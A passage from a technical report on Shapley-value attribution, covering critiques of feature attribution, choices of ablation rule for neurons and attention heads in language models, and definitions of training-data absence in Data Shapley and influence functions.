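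Keeping only the top-ranked feature, $x_2$, leaves two possible outputs, 1 and 1.5, while $x_1$, which is ranked last, determines the output completely. Keeping the top-ranked features does work when the game is additive, meaning that a coalition's value is $v(\varnothing)$ plus its members' scores. Leaving out features with small scores then changes the value very little. An additive model produces such a game under the marginal value function, but $v(S)$ is still an average output, so it doesn't guarantee anything about individual cases.

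### Why scores can be no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general result than the tree example, about attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the reference distribution, which is the efficiency axiom applied to a model. A method is linear in their sense if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_p(x_p)$, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. This definition is narrower than the linearity axiom. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

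The theorem concerns a user who sees the scores for an input and has to decide how the model behaves near it when only one feature changes, for example whether the output rises or falls with income. Any decision rule has a specificity, which is its lowest probability of a correct answer among all models whose output rises, and a sensitivity, which is the lowest among all models whose output falls. A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, and always giving the same answer achieves 1 on one and 0 on the other. For rich model classes, no rule based only on the scores can make the two add up to more than 1.

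A score of 0 doesn't show that a model ignores a feature. By completeness, the score in a one-feature model equals the output at the input minus the average reference output. With input 0 and baseline 1, the models $x(1-x)$ and $-x(1-x)$ both output 0 at both points, so the feature's score is 0 in each model, even though increasing $x$ from 0 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

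The general proof works the same way. It allows any behavior near the input and changes the function farther away until the average reference output produces the desired score. Two models with opposite behavior near the input can therefore have the same score, and two models that are identical there can have very different scores. The construction also works for several features, because Shapley values are linear and the model can be a sum of one-feature functions.

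The proof requires that some reference values lie outside the neighborhood and that the model class be flexible enough to contain the bent functions. Moderately sized neural networks with piecewise linear units meet the second condition.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and trained models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem also occurs outside the worst case. They first consider the simple models $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At the input 1, with suitable baselines centered on zero, the score and the model's slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of cases.

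They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they changed single features by up to 10 percent of their range. They checked whether SHAP scores and integrated gradients could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Both methods were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Simple gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but were also close to guessing on images.

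The tests concerned small changes, while the SHAP scores compared each case with the training data as a whole. The poor results are therefore strong evidence against using such scores to predict the effect of a small change, but they do not show that the scores are wrong as comparisons with the training data.

The theorem also does not apply to linear models, whose behavior these methods recover correctly, or to users who know enough about a model to rule out the bent functions. It does not cover conditional Shapley values, for which Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result but have no proof. The theorem concerns methods that satisfy its stated axioms, and it shows that satisfying them is not enough to reveal local behavior. Sarpong and Commey's summary of the work, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, is therefore inaccurate.

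### The logic-based critique

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set within it is also sufficient. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

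The paper's example is the Boolean function $(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee(\neg x_1\wedge x_3)$. Feature $x_1$ acts as a switch between the other two, so the output equals $x_2$ when $x_1=1$ and $x_3$ when $x_1=0$. All eight inputs are equally likely.

| Input | Output | Minimal sufficient sets | Shapley scores for $x_1,x_2,x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | $\{x_1,x_2\}$ | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3\}$ | 0, 3/8, 1/8 |

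For the input $(1,0,1)$, $x_3$ is irrelevant but gets a score of 1/8. Setting $x_3$ to 1 before the switch is set raises the average output from 1/2 to 3/4, and this increase counts toward its score. For $(1,1,1)$, $x_1$ is relevant but gets a score of zero. Setting $x_1$ to 1 raises the average from 3/4 to 1 if only $x_2$ is present, but lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2 if only $x_3$ is present.

Both faults can also occur for the same input. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Boolean functions where this happens exist for every even number of features from four upward. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends the criticism to continuous models, with an example in which a relevant feature gets a score of zero and an irrelevant one gets 1/2.

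The problems in the table occur with exact scores, so better estimation could not fix them. Huang and Marques-Silva separately found that the SHAP software ranked all the features in the same order as the exact scores in only 3.5 percent of 3,200 cases, a problem that better estimation could fix.

One possible objection to the critics is that they should have defined relevance by the smallest sufficient sets, not by all the minimal ones. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that this would make no difference in most of the examples, because they have only one minimal set. Another objection is that Shapley values can be computed with other value functions. Létoffé and colleagues partly accept this. They blame the value function for the misleading scores, not Shapley's formula, but argue that the established alternatives have faults too.

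Defenders' more basic reply is that the scores correctly answer a different question. *We need to explain our explanations* argues that different valid setups correspond to "semantically distinct questions." In the switch example, the 1/8 for $x_3$ correctly describes average outputs as features become known. The model uses $x_3$, but not when $x_1=1$. This reply justifies the calculation, but not presenting its result as the importance of $x_3$ for this prediction. Early work on Shapley explanations encouraged that reading. Huang and Marques-Silva quote a 2010 paper that promised that any feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get a contribution of 0.

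### Corrected scores and their costs

The correction that Létoffé and colleagues propose keeps the Shapley formula and replaces the value function with

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Fixing more features never removes a guarantee, so contributions cannot cancel, and a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the switch example, the corrected scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for $(1,0,1)$, and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 for $(1,1,1)$. The game for $(1,1,1)$ is the glove game from earlier in the report, with $x_2$ as the left glove.

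The correction makes the first inference safe, but not the third. Suppose a model outputs 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or if $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four equal 1, each gets a corrected score of 1/4, so they tie for the top rank. But keeping only $x_1$ and $x_3$ at 1 doesn't guarantee an output of 1, because the output is 0 if $x_2$ and $x_4$ are both 0.

The corrected scores also contain less information about the output. They are never negative, and they treat small and large changes in a prediction the same way, although the analyst can set a threshold for what counts as a change in a numerical output. They are also harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard even for a class of Boolean circuits on which ordinary Shapley scores have fast exact algorithms.

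For complex models, a program called nuSHAP checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. If that sample is a training set in which each feature value occurs only once, each of the $n$ features gets a score of $1/n$, the same equal split that exact matching produces for conditional Shapley values.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, with more weight on the highest ranks. The average overlap was 0.84 for iris flower data, 0.37 for census records and close to 0 for images of handwritten digits. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools overstates the result for the simplest datasets. The comparison also cannot show which ranking is more useful, because the tools compute scores for different games.

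### Is importance something to share out?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argued in 2020 that Shapley values do not suit the purposes for which people want explanations. According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025), one of their concerns is that efficiency imposes an additive division even when features are correlated or interact. Three simple models, each with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, illustrate what this division can hide.

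| Model | Shapley credits | Output if one feature returns to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both features are needed: $x_1x_2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Each feature adds half: $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either feature is enough: $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose the features are two sources of income and the applicant is about to lose one. The effect on the score ranges from no change to losing all of it, but the credits are the same in all three cases.

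The statisticians Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman raised similar concerns in 2024 about using Shapley values to measure variable importance, or how much each variable helps predict an outcome across a population. According to Reyero Lobo and colleagues' summary of the critique, Shapley values are hard to estimate because they require predictions from every combination of variables, and their size does not correspond to any tangible property. Correlation also distorts them, since a variable can appear less important just because others carry the same information.

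Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed different axioms. A variable should have zero importance exactly when the best prediction does not depend on it. Its importance should be the same as if it were independent of the other variables. In a linear model, its importance should equal its squared coefficient.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that ignoring correlation is not always desirable. The number of rooms in a house and its floor area overlap as predictors of price, so someone interested in each variable's unique contribution would want to discount both. They propose a single minimal axiom that a variable gets zero importance exactly when it is independent of the outcome given all the other variables. Shapley importance violates this axiom because it can credit a variable that is merely correlated with a useful one.

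Under the minimal axiom, two variables that are exact copies both get zero, even if together they determine the outcome, because each is useless once the other is known. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude exact copies by assumption. They warn that selecting the highest-ranked variables does not control the rate of false discoveries, because a ranking alone doesn't account for random variation in the data or the estimates.

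### Several meanings of "irrelevant"

These disputes are partly about what a score of zero should mean. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several definitions. The table applies them to the earlier diabetes example, where carbohydrate intake at breakfast affects the glucose reading but not the disease.

| Kind of irrelevance | A feature is irrelevant if... | Is carbohydrate intake irrelevant? |
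|---|---|---|
| Functional | the model's output does not depend on it | No, an accurate model uses it to correct the glucose reading |
| Marginal statistical | it is independent of the outcome | Yes |
| Conditional statistical | it is independent of the outcome given the other features | No |
| Risk-based | the best available model predicts equally well without it | No |
| Causal | intervening on it does not change the outcome | Yes |

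A feature can also be functionally irrelevant for all inputs, in a neighborhood of one input, or only in the sense that the output has zero slope with respect to it at one point. Each condition implies the next, but not the reverse. In the switch example, $x_3$ has no effect at $(1,0,1)$ but affects the output elsewhere.

Raskutti and colleagues also apply the definitions to fairness. Demographic parity, for instance, requires a model's predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as sex. A model that never sees the attribute can still violate this requirement if it uses features correlated with the attribute. An auditor could therefore correctly report that sex is functionally irrelevant to a lender's model even though men and women have very different approval rates.

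They recommend choosing a definition of irrelevance before choosing a method, then checking whether a zero from that method shows that a feature is irrelevant under that definition. Methods that target different definitions should not be used interchangeably or ranked against each other in benchmarks.

### Testing the behavior directly

When the question is how a model responds to a change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the model. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, a user can try $n$ random values within a range of width $\delta$ and look for any change. Suppose the output somewhere in the range differs from its original value by $\varepsilon$, and that it can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature. The difference can't disappear within a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side of that point, so unless the point is near the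 edge of the range, the probability of missing the change is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five random values have about a 92 percent chance of detecting the change. The number of model evaluations needed rises steeply when several features vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that reaching 90 percent takes about 20,000 evaluations.

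Like the marginal value function, direct tests can involve unrealistic inputs and leave out indirect effects. They also don't divide the gap between an applicant's score and a reference score among the features, as a Shapley attribution is designed to do. A lender could use the attribution to explain that gap, then rerun the model with a higher income before telling the applicant that earning more would help.

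## What changes when the players are neurons or attention heads?

A Shapley attribution can also divide credit among a model's components, such as neurons and attention heads. A neuron outputs a single number, called its activation. An attention head moves information between positions in the text a language model is reading.

An analyst can overwrite any activation while the model runs, so removing a component doesn't require retraining. The hard part is choosing the replacement value. A lender can compare an applicant with someone who has a different income, but an activation has no meaning outside the network to suggest a natural comparison.

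### Choosing a substitute activation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the main ablation rules:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation copies the activation from another input, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation copies it from a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names.
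- Optimal ablation uses the constant that keeps the model's outputs as close as possible to the original ones.

The first three resemble the zero baseline, the mean baseline and the background data for input features.

Suppose a unit outputs 1 on every input, and the model's output equals that number. Zero ablation replaces the unit's output with 0, so the model's output falls from 1 to 0 and the unit gets full credit. Mean ablation replaces it with its average, which is also 1, so the model's output doesn't change and the unit gets no credit. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, describes the general difference. Zero ablation removes both the average activation and the deviation from it, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

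The rule for replacing absent components also matters when components are redundant. Suppose a model outputs $\max(a_1,a_2)$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the activations of two heads and both equal 1 on the current input. Under zero ablation, the empty coalition is worth 0 and every other coalition is worth 1, so each head gets 0.5. If absent heads are set to 0.6 instead, the empty coalition is worth 0.6 and each head gets 0.2. Leave-one-out gives both heads 0 in either case, because the remaining head keeps the output at 1.

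The other rules depend on how the heads behave on other inputs. Suppose both equal 1 on 60 percent of inputs and both equal 0 on the rest.

| Substitute for absent heads | Output with both absent | Credit for each head |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Resampled, both heads from the same input | 0.6 on average | 0.2 |
| Resampled, each head from a separate input | 0.84 on average | 0.08 |
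| Optimal constant for each head on its own | 0 | 0.5 |
| Optimal constants for the pair | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The last two rows measure closeness by squared error. If only one head is missing, a constant of 0 reproduces the output on every input, because the other head supplies it. If both are missing, the pair's best constant output is 0.6. Li and Janson point out that the optimal constants depend on which other components are missing, and that finding them for every candidate set is impractical. A Shapley calculation would have the same problem with its $2^n$ coalitions.

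Li and Janson defend optimal ablation by distinguishing deletion, which removes information about the input, from spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts later layers in a state that never occurred in training. Every rule whose substitute is independent of the input deletes the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any extra loss to spoofing. Their rule suits someone who asks how well the model could do without a component's information. An engineer who plans to delete the component needs zero ablation, which also counts the damage from spoofing.

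### How much does the rule matter in practice?

Li and Janson tested the rules on GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11 percent as much loss as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. Optimal ablation has the lowest loss by definition, so these figures measure only the size of the gaps.

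The ablation methods also ranked components differently. Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. Counterfactual ablation is a reasonable reference for this task, but its ranking is not known to be correct.

The ablation rule also affects judgments about circuits, small sets of connections that should reproduce a behavior when everything else is ablated. On the same task, the lowest loss for a circuit of 1,000 connections was 32 percent lower under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, 62 percent lower than under mean ablation and 88 percent lower than under resampling. Researchers had already identified a circuit for this task by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 percent less loss than theirs. The hand-identified circuit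 looked much worse under the other rules, where even smaller circuits had about 85 percent less loss.

Zero and mean ablation agree more closely in some newer models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1 percent of units most involved in each grammatical task and measured the drop in accuracy. The drops under the two rules correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, including Llama and Mistral, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the five models are very close to zero, so the two rules replace activations with almost the same values, whereas GPT-2's averages are often far from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads in Llama-3.1-8B and found similar drops on a set of math problems, 40.6 under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation. Ablation research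 often uses GPT-2, so its results may exaggerate how much the two rules disagree in other models.

All this evidence comes from ablating one fixed set of components, not from computing Shapley values. Ablating one component in an intact model measures only its marginal contribution when it joins last, which has a weight of $1/n$ in the Shapley average. In the other contributions, more components are missing, so the substitutes could matter more. No one appears to have published a comparison that changes only the ablation rule and measures the effect on Shapley values.

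Such a comparison would take little compute for a small game. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) evaluated all 1,024 coalitions of ten GPT-2 heads in about 21 minutes on a single processor. Studies are scarce partly because the field is small. In a 2025 overview of attribution methods, Zhang and colleagues list only one game-theoretic method for components, Neuron Shapley.

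### Do later layers respond?

After an ablation, the rest of the network normally recomputes, and later components may make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose a main head outputs 1 while a backup head in a later layer outputs 0. If the main head is ablated, the backup outputs 0.8. The analyst can let the backup respond or hold it at 0, its output in the intact model.

| Method | Credit for main head | Credit for backup head |
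|---|---|---|
| Shapley, backup responds | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Shapley, backup held at 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, backup responds | 0.2 | 0 |

Holding the backup head fixed shows which head produced this output, while letting it respond shows what the network can do when parts are missing. When it responds, its credit of 0.4 comes entirely from a situation that never arises in the intact model.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads by considering each head's effect both in the intact model and after the primary heads are ablated. The Shapley value averages over both situations, so it doesn't show which one the credit came from. Methods that test one component at a time can miss backup heads. In the study of ten GPT-2 heads, activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run into another, missed some heads that contributed substantially in pairs.

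Some methods let only part of the network respond when a component is changed. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes pattern-preserving ablation, which records where every head attends in the intact model, then runs the model again with some heads ablated. The remaining heads attend to the same places as before, but the information they copy can change. The study found results similar to those of full ablation. A narrower method in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) rescales a component's direct contribution to the logits, the scores from which the model computes word probabilities, without changing the component's effect on later layers.

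The replacement activation also affects whether redundancy hides a component. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares zeroing a set of heads with patching in their average output from prompts in the opposite condition. It notes that patching can change the response even when other components would compensate for zeroing. In the $\max(a_1,a_2)$ example, replacing one head's activation with 0 has no effect while the other stays at 1, but replacing it with 3 raises the output to 3.

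A programming error can look like a choice of ablation rule. GPT-2 mixes the outputs of its heads through a matrix. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed part of the output after this mixing, which removed a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. On a word-copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. A Shapley calculation that used this code would estimate values for the wrong game, and sampling more coalitions would not correct the error.

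### Choosing the unit and the quantity to explain

The players can be neurons, heads, whole layers or features that a second network has learned to extract. Merging players can change their combined credit. If a model's output is $\max(a_1,a_2)\cdot a_3$ and all three head activations equal 1, zero ablation produces the glove game again, with the third head as the left glove. Counting the first two heads as one player therefore raises their combined credit from 1/3 to 1/2. Leave-one-out scores change more, from 0 for each of the two redundant heads to 1 for the pair.

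Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes their credits hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by rewriting a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) applied six attribution methods to both neurons and learned features in a model that identifies Alzheimer's disease. For a simple gradient-based method, switching to learned features barely changed how stable the scores were under small changes to the input. The larger gains came from adding another network that combined the methods. The study did not compute Shapley values over coalitions of ablated features.

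Zero is also a more natural baseline for learned features, since most of them are inactive on most inputs. But the dictionary never reproduces the activations perfectly, so the analyst has to decide whether to treat the leftover error as another player or include it in every coalition.

Accuracy is easy to interpret but can hide a component's effect. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 got 0 percent of arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it scored 99.5 percent, and an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answers. The log-probability of the correct answer changes in both cases. Ablating one of the five heads with the largest effects lowered this log-probability by an average of 0.412 on new copying examples, compared with 0.029 for a random head. It remained unclear whether these heads are specific to copying. They affected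 copying more than arithmetic, but this gap was not clearly larger than for random heads, and the difference shrank in a larger rerun.

### Neuron Shapley and its successors

Neuron Shapley (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) treats an image classifier's filters as players. The paper refers to "zeroing out" filters but uses mean ablation, to keep the average signal passing through each layer unchanged.

Their algorithm starts with the full network and removes filters in a random order. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, it assigns no further contributions in that order. The scores therefore reflect only coalitions large enough for the network to work. This shortcut is sensible when smaller coalitions have almost no accuracy, but it would not suit a value function such as a logit, which can still change after accuracy has collapsed.

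Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley scores cut the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74 to 38 percent, and removing 20 cut it to 8 percent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a method based on integrated gradients, about twice as many had to be removed to reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing.

Ghorbani and Zou also changed the value function. To study fairness, they used a gender classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of faces as the value function and removed the filters with the most negative scores. The classifier's accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7 to 81.9 percent. In another test, the value function combined an attacker's success in fooling Inception-v3 with the loss of ordinary accuracy. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.3 with the original ones, although the network and the ablation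 rule were the same. Removing the top 16 filters cut the attack's success from nearly 100 percent to 0.1 percent and ordinary accuracy from 74 to 67 percent, but the modified network was still vulnerable to attacks designed specifically for it.

These tests show that the scores identify filters whose removal matters, but not that mean ablation was the right choice, because the tests also removed filters by mean ablation.

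Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, extended the approach to larger models and to outputs with many parts, calling it multi-perturbation Shapley-value analysis. They used zero ablation for neurons and filters. In an image generator, they gave each filter a separate credit for every pixel, in effect treating each pixel as a separate game.

Removing a group of filters responsible for brown hair produced people with blond hair, and removing a group for blond hair produced brunettes. Even with zero ablation, removing one feature can make another appear. The credit assigned to the "brown hair" filters therefore measures the difference between brown hair and whatever the rest of the network produces without them.

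Dixit and colleagues also studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 subnetworks called experts, of which it uses two per layer for each token. They measured each expert's contribution to arithmetic, language identification and knowledge of capital cities. Removing one expert in an early layer lowered average accuracy by 16 percent from 87.8 percent, while removing all seven others in that layer had little effect. On a separate set of math problems, the full model's accuracy was about 65 percent. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered it by 14 percent, and removing the 40 that contributed most reduced it to zero.

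The calculation sampled 1,000 orders and took almost nine days on one graphics processor. For 256 players and a value between 0 and 1, the sampling bound given earlier allows an error of about 0.14, while the average credit can't exceed 0.004. Actual errors are probably far smaller, since most contributions are tiny, but 1,000 orders may not be enough to rank the less important experts reliably.

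### A game built from entropies

Some games measure an internal quantity without ablating any components. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) recorded which positions each head attended to most on 500 math problems. The value of a coalition is the joint entropy of its heads' records, a measure of how varied they are together. A head's credit therefore reflects the variety of its attention patterns, and a head could score highly without affecting the model's answers.

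Bouchaffra keeps only the terms for single heads and pairs:

$$\phi_i=H_i+\frac12\sum_{j\ne i}I(i;j)$$

Here $H_i$ is the entropy of head $i$, and $I(i;j)$ is the mutual information between two heads, or how much their records overlap. The plus sign is an error. According to the paper's own general formula, the term for a pair is $H_{ij}-H_i-H_j$, which equals $-I(i;j)$. If two heads always show the same result of a fair coin flip, each has an entropy of 1 bit and so does the pair. The Shapley value gives each head 0.5, but the published formula gives each 1.5, for a total of 3 in a game worth 1. (The appendix reverses the sign of the entropy in $v$, which makes the pair term positive but the single-head entropy term negative.)

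The reported evidence of redundancy is also doubtful. Mutual information in BERT's first layer was about 6.215 for nearly every pair of heads. That is the natural logarithm of 500, the maximum for 500 examples, and it occurs when no two examples give the same record for either head. Two unrelated heads would then score as high as two identical ones. The same limit could explain the negative three-head terms that the paper presents as a sign of higher-order redundancy.

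The score still had some use for pruning. Removing the lowest-scoring 20 percent of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing 20 percent at random raised it to about 38. When 12 percent or fewer were removed, random removal sometimes did better. The score was compared only with random pruning, so the result does not show that the game-theoretic part of the score helped.

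### A game chosen to fit attention flow

Attention weights measure how much each position in a text draws on the others. Attention flow, proposed in 2020, treats these weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest flow through the network. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves that these flows are Shapley values of a particular game.

The players are the tokens in one layer. The flow is calculated once for the whole network, and $v(S)$ is the part that passes through the tokens in $S$. Blocking a token removes exactly its own flow, whichever other tokens are present. Its marginal contribution therefore always equals that flow, and so does its Shapley value, which is the average of its marginal contributions.

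The proof is correct, but a similar one works for any list of numbers. If each coalition's value is the sum of its members' scores, players with scores of 5, 3 and 1 have Shapley values of 5, 3 and 1. The axioms hold for that game but guarantee nothing about the model's prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their result applies only to total flow, but they also suggest that a token with flow in one layer and none in the next has already given up all its information about the answer. The null-player axiom shows only that the token carries no flow.

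"Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations" claims that leave-one-out values can't be Shapley values of any game outside degenerate cases. This is incorrect, because the two are equal whenever a coalition's value is the sum of its members' separate values, as in the paper's own attention-flow game.

Recalculating the flow for each coalition would define a different game. Suppose two tokens can each send 1 unit through a shared connection with a capacity of 1. The original calculation might send the whole unit through the first token, giving the tokens credits of 1 and 0. With recalculation, either token can send the unit alone, so each gets a credit of 0.5.

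### Passing credit back layer by layer

Some methods, such as Deep SHAP, apply the Shapley value within each layer and pass the credit backward, so the result depends on how the network computes its output. In the earlier $x_1x_2x_3$ example from Sundararajan and Najmi, whichever input the network multiplies last gets half the credit instead of a third.

The differences can grow with depth. Consider four inputs, again all at 1 with a baseline of zero. If a network multiplies them one after another, their credits are 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies them in two pairs and then multiplies the two results, each input gets 1/4.

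Input attributions are defective if they differ between networks that compute the same function but are wired differently. Some dependence on wiring is unavoidable when the players are components, because a unit that computes $x_1x_2$ exists only in a network that multiplies those two inputs first.

*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses a local game of this kind inside a single attention head. The players are the head's query and key channels, which determine where it attends, and its value channel, which determines what it copies. An absent channel takes its activation from a contrasting prompt. Three players form only eight coalitions, so the exact Shapley values are easy to calculate. The method then combines the three shares with other scores to rate the connections from earlier components. The Shapley axioms apply to the division within the head, but not necessarily to the combined ratings.

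## What does it mean for a training example to be absent?

An analyst can remove a feature or an activation by overwriting it and running the model again. A training example has already shaped the model's weights, so removing it means working out what the model would have been without it. Researchers define that alternative model in several ways, and the same example can get positive credit under one definition and negative credit under another.

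### The retraining game

Under the standard definition, used in Ghorbani and Zou's Data Shapley, an example is absent when the model is trained from scratch without it. The value $v(S)$ is the test score of a model trained from scratch on the subset $S$, so measuring one marginal contribution takes two training runs, one with the example and one without it. In practice, Ghorbani and Zou add examples one at a time in a random order and retrain after each addition. Once the score is close to that of the full dataset, they count the remaining contributions in that order as zero. This shortcut skips large subsets, unlike the one in Neuron Shapley, which skips small ones.

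The game needs a baseline even though nothing has to replace a removed example, because it depends on how models would perform in situations that may never arise, such as training on no data. A model trained on no data could be given the score of a random guess, the score of an untrained network, or zero for giving no answer. *Computing a Data Dividend* (2019), which analyzes classifiers that copy the labels of nearby examples, uses separate values for a correct answer, an incorrect answer, and "no decision."

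Raising $v(\varnothing)$ by $c$ lowers the credit of each of the $n$ examples by $c/n$. The ranking stays the same, but some credits can become negative. Suppose a model trained on 1,000 examples is 90 percent accurate. The average credit is 0.0009 if the empty set scores 0, and 0.0004 if it scores 0.5. An example whose credit is 0.0003 in the first case has a credit of −0.0002 in the second. The sign matters because analysts often delete examples with negative credit, as Ghorbani and Zou did when they adapted models to new data.

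Very small subsets also have a large effect. Each subset size has the same total weight, so with 1,000 examples, subsets of fewer than ten count as much as subsets of 990 or more. The first few examples usually improve a model much more than the last few. If accuracy rises from 50 percent with no data to 80 percent with ten examples and 90 percent with all 1,000, three quarters of the credit comes from the first ten examples added, although nobody would deploy a model trained on ten examples. An analyst can exclude very small subsets, but the choice of cutoff also affects the credits.

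Training is usually also random, because the initial weights and the order of the data vary from run to run. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that this randomness can make the estimated credits unstable. They add that even perfect estimates would describe an example's average contribution to the models that the algorithm might produce, not its contribution to the particular model that someone trained and deployed.

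The last hidden choice is whether to retune the training settings for each subset. Ghorbani and Zou treat the learning algorithm as a black box that stays the same for every subset, but engineers normally tune settings such as the learning rate for the full dataset. If the number of passes through the data stays fixed, a model trained on a tenth of the data makes only a tenth as many updates. A low score may then reflect too little training as well as too little data. Retuning for each subset would measure what a careful engineer could achieve with that data, but it would define a different game and require much more computation.

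### Seven answers for one small model

Suppose a model ignores its inputs and always predicts the average of its training labels. With labels 1, 4 and 7, it predicts 4. The table shows each example's credit for that prediction under different definitions of absence, rounded to two decimals.

| What absence means | Label 1 | Label 4 | Label 7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on subsets; with no data, predict 0 | −0.92 | 1.33 | 3.58 | 4 |
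| Retrain on subsets; with no data, predict 4 | −2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Remove one example and retrain | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Reduce one example's weight slightly, then scale up the effect | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Skip the example's part of each update; one step from 0 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 4 |
| Skip the example's part of each update; three steps from 0 | −1.67 | 1.33 | 4.33 | 4 |
| Replace the labels with 0 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 4 |

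The example with label 1 gets negative credit when absence means deletion, because the average is higher without it. If absence instead means changing its label to 0, the example gets positive credit, because that change lowers the average.

### Removing or reweighting one example

For training data, leave-one-out means retraining without one example. Without the label 7, the average falls to 2.5, so that example's credit is 1.5. Leave-one-out avoids the problems of tiny subsets but, as with attention heads, misses the importance of examples that can replace one another. In Ghorbani and Zou's tests, analysts looked for mislabeled examples by checking those with the lowest credit first. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for logistic regression, but for the two other models it did about as well as checking at random.

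Influence functions avoid retraining by asking how the model would respond to a tiny change in one example's weight. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, set out the standard derivation. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples. If example $z$ then gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the loss on a test example changes at the rate

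$$\mathcal I(z)=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

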